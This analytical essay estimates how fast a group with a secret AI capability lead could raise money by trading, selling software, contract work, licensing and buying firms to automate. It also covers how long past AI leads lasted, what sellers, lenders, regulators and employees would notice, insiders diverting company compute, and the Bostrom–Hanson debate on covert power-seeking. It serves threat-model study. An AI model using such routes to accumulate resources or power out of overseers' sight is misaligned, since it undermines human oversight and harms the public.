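Smaller private firms are cheaper and simpler to buy. Suppose a group buys a company that processes insurance claims, with revenue of $100 million a year and an operating profit of $10 million. The price is $80 million, or eight times profit, and the group borrows half of it. The group's AI system then replaces $30 million of labour a year at a computing cost of $6 million, which raises the profit to $34 million. At eight times profit, the company is now worth $272 million. Subtracting the $40 million loan leaves the group with $232 million, 5.8 times the $40 million it invested.

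By comparison, the earlier trading strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 3 would take about three years to multiply capital by 5.8 if the group were limited to positions worth twice its capital. The purchase looks much better, but its result is sensitive to several assumptions.

| Change | Yearly profit | Price as a multiple of profit | Group's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $34 million | 8 | $232 million |
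| AI saves half as much | $22 million | 8 | $136 million |
| Clients get a 10 percent price cut | $24 million | 8 | $152 million |
| Departing staff take a tenth of the revenue | $29 million | 8 | $192 million |
| Buyers doubt that the profit will last | $34 million | 4 | $96 million |
| Half the savings, a 10 percent price cut and a lower multiple | $12 million | 6 | $32 million |

No single change in the table causes a loss, but the group loses a fifth of its stake under the moderately worse assumptions in the last row.

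The example also leaves out the time needed to make the savings. If the group phases them in evenly over the first year, they come to $12 million that year, on top of the original $10 million profit. Interest at 10 percent costs $4 million, and three months' pay for the dismissed workers costs $7.5 million. That leaves the group $10.5 million before tax, about a quarter of what it put in. After the first four months, it would be saving at a rate of $8 million a year but would have saved only $1.3 million. Companies that use public AI expect to wait longer. In a December 2025 survey of 60 finance chiefs at large American companies, PYMNTS found that 39.1 percent expected very positive returns from generative AI within one to two years.

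Clients could take back much of the gain by negotiating lower prices. A 24 percent cut would return the profit to its original $10 million. Clients could probably get a cut like that once competing firms had equally good AI, because those firms' costs would have fallen too. Long contracts, such as the two-, three- or five-year terms ADT's subscribers sign, delay price cuts. But if clients pay by the hour, the firm's revenue falls as soon as it needs fewer hours.

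The people the group wants to keep may also leave after seeing colleagues lose their jobs. The table assumes that the firm loses a tenth of its revenue and that its costs fall by half that amount. Buyers often pay key staff to stay. In February 2026 ADT paid $170 million in cash for Origin, whose technology uses home wifi signals to detect people, and said it expected to sell products based on the technology from 2027 (ADT 2026). ADT also granted 46 of Origin's employees about 8.1 million shares, which they receive over three years, partly depending on performance. At ADT's share price just before the takeover offer, those shares were worth about $55 million, nearly a third of the price ADT paid for Origin.

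Turning the firm's higher value into cash may be the hardest part, because its profit depends on a secret system. A buyer would want the right to keep using the system, so the group would in effect be selling access to it. If an equivalent system were already on the market, the buyer wouldn't need the group's, but competitors could use one too, so the buyer would expect prices to fall.

The group could instead borrow against the firm. Its first loan was four times the firm's profit. At the same ratio, it could borrow $136 million against a profit of $34 million, repay the original $40 million and take out $96 million in cash. That is more than twice its stake, and the group would still own both the firm and the system. However, lenders would normally want about a year of accounts showing the higher profit first.

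### Funds that buy firms to automate them

PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026) describes how investors have begun buying accounting firms, rental agencies and call centres to rebuild them with AI. The venture capital firm General Catalyst has helped create about a dozen companies that do this. One of them, Long Lake, has made 40 acquisitions in two and a half years and runs the same AI platform, Nexus, in all of them.

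General Catalyst says that Nexus saves the best managers of homeowners' associations more than 65 hours a month, and that each payroll processor can handle over 30 percent more work. A firm could then do the same work with about 23 percent fewer processors. If the claims company in the example spends $70 million a year on labour, cutting that by the same percentage would save about $16 million, close to the half-savings row in the table. But General Catalyst is describing its own investment, and its figures measure work rather than profit.

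A much stronger system might save more. Long Lake's chief executive, Alex Taubman, already claims that Nexus does five times as well as general models such as ChatGPT on the company's internal tests, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El nuevo playbook de adquisiciones del Valle del Silicio*, apparently a Spanish version of a CNBC report. According to the article, Long Lake also places engineers inside the companies it buys because it believes years of such work make the changes last. A secret system could presumably do some of the engineers' work, but it would still have to learn how each company operates.

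Thrive Holdings, founded in 2025, has bought more than 75 businesses, mostly in accounting, IT and building services. It has only about 30 engineers, according to the Greek publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026). OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings in December 2025 and supplies researchers and engineers to the acquired businesses. This arrangement is probably the closest precedent for insiders earning money from their system through companies they buy. An AI company with such a stake could let the businesses use an unreleased model, and outsiders might see only that the businesses' costs were falling.

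All these buyers rely on outside capital. PYMNTS's *Thrive Holdings Raises $2 Billion to Buy and Rewire Services Firms* (2026) reports that Thrive raised the money in the summer of 2026. Funds run by the investment firm Apollo are financing Thrive's purchase of ADT. Lightspeed, another venture capital firm, has raised more than $750 million to buy eight to ten businesses, or about $75 million to $95 million each before any borrowing. In December Aries announced $500 million in financing led by General Catalyst. Aries said its platform had improved sales and sped up product development, but it gave no profit figures.

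Thrive, Long Lake and Aries plan to keep the companies they buy permanently, so their record doesn't show whether a later buyer would pay eight times the higher profit.

### The Cursor and Hugging Face deals

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor gives some idea of how fast a determined buyer can move. In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy the company, or to pay $10 billion to work with it instead, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reported that SpaceX listed its own shares on 12 June and signed a binding agreement within days. The deal took effect on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The purchase took about four months from the April announcement to completion, so a buyer with a four-month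 lead would have used it up by the time a similar deal closed.

SpaceX and Cursor started working together before the purchase was complete. By mid-June, Cursor's staff had spent weeks in the offices of SpaceX's AI division building a joint model, The Decoder reports. The companies released it in July. A partnership can therefore provide some of the benefits of a purchase earlier, but the partner's staff then see the buyer's technology before the buyer controls their company.

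SpaceX also paid the $60 billion entirely in its own shares, about 3 percent of a company worth over $2 trillion. Executives at a valuable AI company could do the same with their board's approval. A private group would have to pay cash, because sellers who didn't know about its capability would have no reason to want its shares.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, started just as quickly but will take longer to finish. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company approached Nvidia during the summer and the two quickly reached an agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. They signed on 2 September. If regulators approve the deal, Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, four to ten months after signing, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion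 Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. The price is about $11.9 billion, plus up to $1 billion in shares for employees who join Nvidia.

*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of around $150 million. Nobody could recover that price by cutting labour costs. Nvidia is presumably paying for Hugging Face's position among more than 18 million developers, much as SpaceX wanted Cursor's customers. Companies in that position also do not need to accept an offer. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that a year earlier Delangue turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued Hugging Face at $7 billion.

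### What sellers, lenders, regulators and employees learn

The owners of a private company learn who is buying it and that the buyer has the money. American law generally doesn't require the buyer to explain why the company is worth more to him than to them. In 1815 a New Orleans merchant bought tobacco after learning, before the seller did, that the war with Britain was over. The price soon rose by 30 to 50 percent. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the U.S. Supreme Court said that he did not have to share the news but must not mislead the seller. Sellers who keep some shares, or whose final payment depends on later profits, would still see the company's accounts after the sale.

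Takeovers of listed companies involve many more people, and even large private deals often leak. The Information reported Nvidia's talks with Hugging Face about a week before the companies confirmed them. In a public deal, other bidders also learn that someone values the target above its market price. ADT's board could look for better offers until 28 November, according to finanzen.at's *ADT* (2026).

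The lender in the services-firm example would rely on the firm's existing profit, so it wouldn't need to know about the plan to automate. It would still ask who owned the buyer and where the group's $40 million had come from, and after making the loan it would receive regular accounts. If profit more than tripled in a year, "we use AI" would be an ordinary explanation, but a lender that had financed several such buyers might notice that this one was cutting costs about twice as fast as the others.

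The $80 million purchase would be too small to require an antitrust filing. Filings for larger deals include documents written for the buyer's directors or senior executives about expected savings. If the buyer told its board in a presentation that a new AI system would replace $30 million of labour, the antitrust agencies would receive that presentation, though they would have to keep it confidential.

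The agencies now get less information than they did in 2025. The FTC had expanded the filing form that February, but a federal court ruled the expansion unlawful. On 19 March 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Ciani-Dausch, Schwartz and Belin, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Denies FTC's Motion to Stay Ruling*). While the case continues, companies no longer have to describe their markets, list customers and suppliers or give details of officers and directors (Baker Botts, *Fifth Circuit Denies FTC's Stay Request*).

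Employees would probably learn the most about the capability, because they would see what the system did each day and could compare it with AI tools they had used before. If each job costs $75,000 a year, replacing $30 million of labour means dismissing 400 people. American employers with at least 100 staff generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and many states publish these notices. The dismissed workers would know which tasks the system had taken over and how well it did them, and some would look for jobs at competing firms.

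## How much a lead could yield before rivals catch up

A trader can start within days, while a group that buys a company needs months to complete the purchase and about another year to cut the company's costs. How much either earns from a lead depends on how long rivals take to get an equivalent system. Nobody has a record of secret leads, so the evidence comes mainly from models that companies have released.

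### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led in turn. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days.

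A company's lead over its rivals can last much longer than seven weeks, because the next leading model often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. Based on the dates and scores in Epoch AI's tables, OpenAI also held first place from April to November 2025, with four models. However, Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, so a rival may have been nearly level throughout. According to Epoch, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a company two points behind is less than two months behind.

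A lead also loses much of its value once anyone can download an equivalent open-weight model, because customers then pay little more than the cost of running it. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from their October 2025 estimate of three months. They also put the average gap at eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace, so the estimated lag depends on the method. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

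In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

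A lead on the hardest tasks can be longer than the average lead. A later open-weight model, Kimi K3, outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test, but The Decoder reports that it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at offensive hacking. A group whose secret capability is a single difficult skill might therefore keep its lead longer than the index suggests.

Income from software and contracts could also fall before rivals fully catch up, because many customers only need a system good enough for their work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion.

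### The hidden part of a lead

Public rankings measure a lead from a model's release, but a secret lead starts when the system first works. In *How useful is the information you get*, an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that OpenAI finished the first and largest stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it. Adding those months to GPT-4's 352 days in first place gives a lead of about a year and a half. They also say that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. An early version existed by November 2023, 14 months before DeepSeek released a comparable model, though the early version was presumably weaker than the o1 that OpenAI released.

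Buck and Anders think companies keep fewer such secrets now, because competition pushes them to release models sooner. They guess that working inside a leading AI company is about as informative as seeing two and a half months into the future. Their guess is about information useful for AI safety, so it is only a loose guide to how far ahead unreleased models are.

Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). It announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, for cybersecurity work. On 28 May it said it would release models with comparable hacking skills to all customers within weeks (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June, fifteen weeks after staff first got access to Mythos Preview.

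Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was probably shorter than fifteen weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI names it alongside Mythos Preview as one of the largest jumps in hacking skill it has seen. If the two models were roughly equal, Anthropic's lead was at most about eight weeks, and less if OpenAI had been using GPT-5.5 internally before releasing it.

A group that compares its system only with models on sale will overestimate its lead, because it leaves out rivals' unreleased models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists three models that companies gave only to selected users in the first five months of 2026, so the public can't test some of the strongest systems. The tests can also mislead. The newsletter Interconnects notes that common indexes run models in a simple standard setup, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

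The estimate below therefore uses leads of seven weeks, four months and a year. Seven weeks is typical for a single released model, and four months is about the average lag of open-weight models. A year would be unusual today but possible for a well-kept secret or a skill that rivals find hard to copy.

### Assumptions for a combined estimate

The estimate covers two groups, one starting with $10 million and the other with $1 billion. It counts only the cash each group has when its lead ends, before tax, and excludes run rates and the value of companies the group owns.

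Each group puts nine tenths of its capital into trading. The rest pays for computing, wages and launching the other businesses. The estimate treats that money as spent so that the same dollar doesn't earn a profit twice.

| Route | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Sharpe ratio of 1; positions worth twice the capital | Sharpe ratio of 3; full Kelly bets; at most $6.6 billion of profit a year |
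| Software | Ten companies pay $100,000 each, all after the seventh month | Revenue of $1 million in seven weeks, $10 million in four months and $90 million in a year |
| Contract work | One marketplace team, earning $8,000, $26,000 and $89,000 over the three periods | Ten such teams at first, then 25 large contracts that pay $2.5 million a month from the seventh month |
| Patents and licences | Nothing | One upfront payment of $20 million after ten months |

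The $6.6 billion cap is the Medallion fund's average yearly profit. The high case for software roughly follows Lovable's growth. Half of the revenue from software, licences and large contracts goes on further costs. The $1 billion group launches ten software products and signs five licences, but earns no more from contract work because too few clients trust it.

The totals leave out three other ways of raising money. Buying a company would use capital already in trading. If the group pays $80 million for the claims-processing firm in the earlier example, borrows half of it, and closes the deal after four months, it would have eight months left in the year to collect savings. With the savings and redundancy payments phased in evenly, it would receive about $4 million in cash over that period, or 11 percent of its $40 million stake. The low case for trading returns 20 percent over the whole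 year. The purchase could still be the better investment over several years, because the firm may be worth far more.

A bet on AI progress would also need the capital used for trading, but only at the end of the lead, when the group could close its other positions and bet on how share prices will react to the news. In the earlier example, a group that was 90 percent sure which way a share would move typically gained 73 percent, but it would lose 83 percent of its capital if it was wrong.

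A $1 billion funding round like SSI's first would in effect put the $10 million group in the position of the $1 billion group, although money from investors isn't income.

### What the two groups would have

At a Sharpe ratio of 3, $10 million invested entirely in trading would typically become $18 million in seven weeks, $45 million in four months and $900 million in a year, if the market could absorb the trades. The table shows the totals for all four routes, with a tenth of the capital set aside.

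| Starting capital | Case | Seven weeks | Four months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Low | $9.2 million | $9.6 million | $11 million |
| $10 million | High | $17 million | $46 million | $870 million |
| $1 billion | Low | $920 million | $960 million | $1.1 billion |
| $1 billion | High | $1.6 billion | $3.0 billion | $7.9 billion |

In the low case, both groups have less money after four months than they started with, because they have paid their start-up costs and earned little. In the high case, over 90% of the one-year total comes from trading. The richer group starts with a hundred times as much money as the poorer one but ends the year with only nine times as much, because it reaches the limit on trading profits after about six weeks.

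The high case combines several optimistic assumptions. The next table changes one at a time, for a one-year lead.

| Change to the high case | $10 million start | $1 billion start |
|---|---|---|
| None | $870 million | $7.9 billion |
| Sharpe ratio of 1 | $76 million | $2.0 billion |
| Positions of at most twice the capital | $77 million | $2.1 billion |
| Positions of at most ten times the capital | $170 million | $6.9 billion |
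| Trading profits of up to $40 billion a year | $870 million | $29 billion |
| No income from software | $830 million | $7.4 billion |

The small group's final capital depends most on its Sharpe ratio, and almost as much on the limit on borrowing. Few lenders would finance full Kelly bets at a Sharpe ratio of 3. With positions of ten times its capital, the group would finish with $170 million, which seems a more realistic upper limit even if the edge is real. The richer group's result changes most if it is assumed to be able to earn as much as Jane Street.

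No published evidence shows that an AI system can reach a Sharpe ratio of 3 after costs, and even the low case assumes a useful trading edge. A small group that found it had no edge could keep its $9 million in cash. If its other businesses all matched the high case, the group would have about $14 million after four months and $70 million after a year.

Cutting the lead from a year to four months would reduce the small group's high-case total from $870 million to $46 million. The total would also be lower if rivals began to catch up before the lead ended, because the estimate assumes that the group's edge stays constant until the last day.

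### The routes compared

The figures in this table come from the examples and estimates for each route. The trading speed assumes full Kelly betting at a Sharpe ratio of 3.

| Route | Speed | Capacity | Starting capital | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Starts in days; money doubles every eight weeks | About $6.6 billion a year for Medallion | Any amount; large loans need a prime broker | Brokers and regulators see the trades but not the method |
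| Bets on AI progress | One payoff, when the news comes out | Billions of dollars for the largest shares | All the capital the group can spare | Large stakes appear in public filings |
| Software | Weeks for consumers; seven months or more for companies | About $90 million in the first year at Lovable's pace | Computing, advertising and support | Customers and competitors can examine the product |
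| Contract work | Two weeks for small jobs; about seven months for large contracts | About $30 million a year for ten people | Almost none | Each client sees one job; a marketplace sees them all |
| Patents and licences | Ten months or more for a drug | $20 million to $115 million upfront in most recent drug deals | Laboratory tests and filing fees | Names and designs become public, usually after 18 months |
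| Investors | Weeks for famous founders; otherwise two to four months | $1 billion to $5 billion a round for famous founders | A reputation | Investors, staff and often the press know about the company |
| Buying companies | Three to nine months to close, then about a year to cut costs | Limited by what the group can pay or borrow | Often half the price or more | Employees see what the system can do |

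Trading is the only route that can raise large sums quickly and is unlikely to reveal the method, but it depends on an ability that no public AI system has demonstrated. There is much stronger evidence that companies can earn money from software, but few grow as fast as Lovable, and those that do become well known.

A group would probably use the routes one after another. Contract work could give a poor group its first trading capital, and a year of audited profits could help it raise money or borrow to buy a company. But a four-month lead leaves time for perhaps one or two of these steps.

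### Using chips to earn money or to improve the AI

A group also has to decide how to use its computing power, since chips used for trading or writing software can't train a better AI at the same time. Renting more chips may be difficult. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

Suppose an advanced chip rents for $3 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. If the small group spent its whole $1 million start-up budget on computing, it could rent about 114 chips for four months. Those chips would perform less than 1 percent of the calculations that OpenAI needed to train GPT-5, based on an Epoch AI estimate of the total that Epoch labels speculative. The richer group could spend its $100 million on 11,400 chips over the same period and perform nearly three quarters of that total. So the small group could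 perhaps refine its system but could hardly train a new one on the scale of GPT-5, while the richer group might come close.

Whether research is worth the lost income depends heavily on how much of the lead remains. Suppose a group that would otherwise be compounding at a Sharpe ratio of 3 stops trading for the first month and uses all its chips for research. The group breaks even over a one-year lead if the research raises the ratio by about 4 percent. The required improvement is about 15 percent over a four-month lead and about 60 percent over a seven-week lead. A group whose trades are already limited by price impact needs smaller improvements, of about 3, 10 and 38 percent, because its profit grows with the cube of its edge.

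A small group could earn money with a small share of its computing power and use the rest for research. The marketplace team in the earlier example needed very little computing, and most of its delays came from finding clients and waiting for payment. A trading system that makes decisions once a day might also need few chips.

Insiders at an AI company face a harder choice, because the company could sell the output of every chip they use. OpenAI's 2025 accounts imply about $1.74 of revenue for each dollar of direct cost. At that rate, diverting $10 million a month of computing from customers to a secret project would cost the company about $17 million a month in sales, which would give its managers good reason to ask where the capacity had gone.

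Forethought argues that automating AI research could let the leading project pull away from its rivals. If so, research could also lengthen the lead, and chips would be worth more in research than in almost any business. An extra month of lead would bring the $1 billion group about $550 million at its maximum rate of trading profit. For a group trying to gain power, the better AI would probably be worth more than the money.

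There is little sign that this had begun by April 2026. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had improved more than the previous trend predicted, but attributed the extra gain to factors other than AI speeding up its research. It concluded that the model could not compress two years of progress into one, though it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. Anthropic was judging its own system, and outsiders could not fully check its reasoning.

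### Is money a bottleneck?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists economic productivity among the abilities that could help a superintelligent system gain power, because the system could use the money to buy influence, services and hardware. Tegmark's Omegas get rich within months and then move on to politics. In both accounts, a capable enough AI can make money quickly, so lack of money would delay a small group only briefly.

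The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful that a small team could outgrow the rest of the world. In a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that began in 2008, he argued that progress mostly comes from many small improvements spread across the economy, and that a project that keeps its work to itself gives up the benefits of trading with everyone else.

Bostrom and Hanson disagree largely about how much better the AI is. Turning $10 million into $1 billion in seven weeks by trading alone would require a Sharpe ratio of more than 8 and lenders willing to finance enormous positions. Bostrom was writing about systems far beyond human ability, which might manage this or find a route nobody has thought of. For a system only a few months ahead of its rivals, Hanson's view fits the evidence better, since a better AI does not shorten a 60-day invoice or a 30-day antitrust waiting period.

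Even the high-case totals are small compared with what the largest technology companies spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026. That is about $2 billion a day, mostly for AI. At that rate, the four companies would spend the richer group's $7.9 billion in four days and the small group's $870 million in less than eleven hours.

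These companies are short of chips, power and buildings as well as money. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. A secret group with several billion dollars would be competing for the same resources, and might have to wait behind customers that had ordered years earlier unless it paid much more.

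The leading AI companies rely heavily on outside money. OpenAI promised investors in its consulting firm a minimum return of 17.5 percent, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. The technology giants are also borrowing at record levels and selling shares to pay for AI, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Investors have become less patient with this spending. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value one day in October after its advertising sales slowed.

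The companies' dependence on outside money is good evidence that no secret route pays enough to develop frontier AI at their scale, but weak evidence about what their systems could earn in the market. A company that could double its money every eight weeks would not promise anyone 17.5 percent, but a laboratory with a less profitable, though still excellent, trading system would need investors and customers. The high case for a group with $1 billion is a gain of $6.9 billion in a year, only a third of OpenAI's operating loss in 2025. A laboratory might also decline to trade for legal reasons or to protect its reputation, as Google reportedly did with DeepMind.

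A small private group may not need that much. If it ended a year-long lead with $170 million, it could buy as much computing as Epoch estimates GPT-5's training used, at the same $3 an hour. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the cost of developing a frontier system grows about 2.5-fold a year. The group could therefore afford the computing for an older generation of AI, and it would still need the data and staff to use that computing well.
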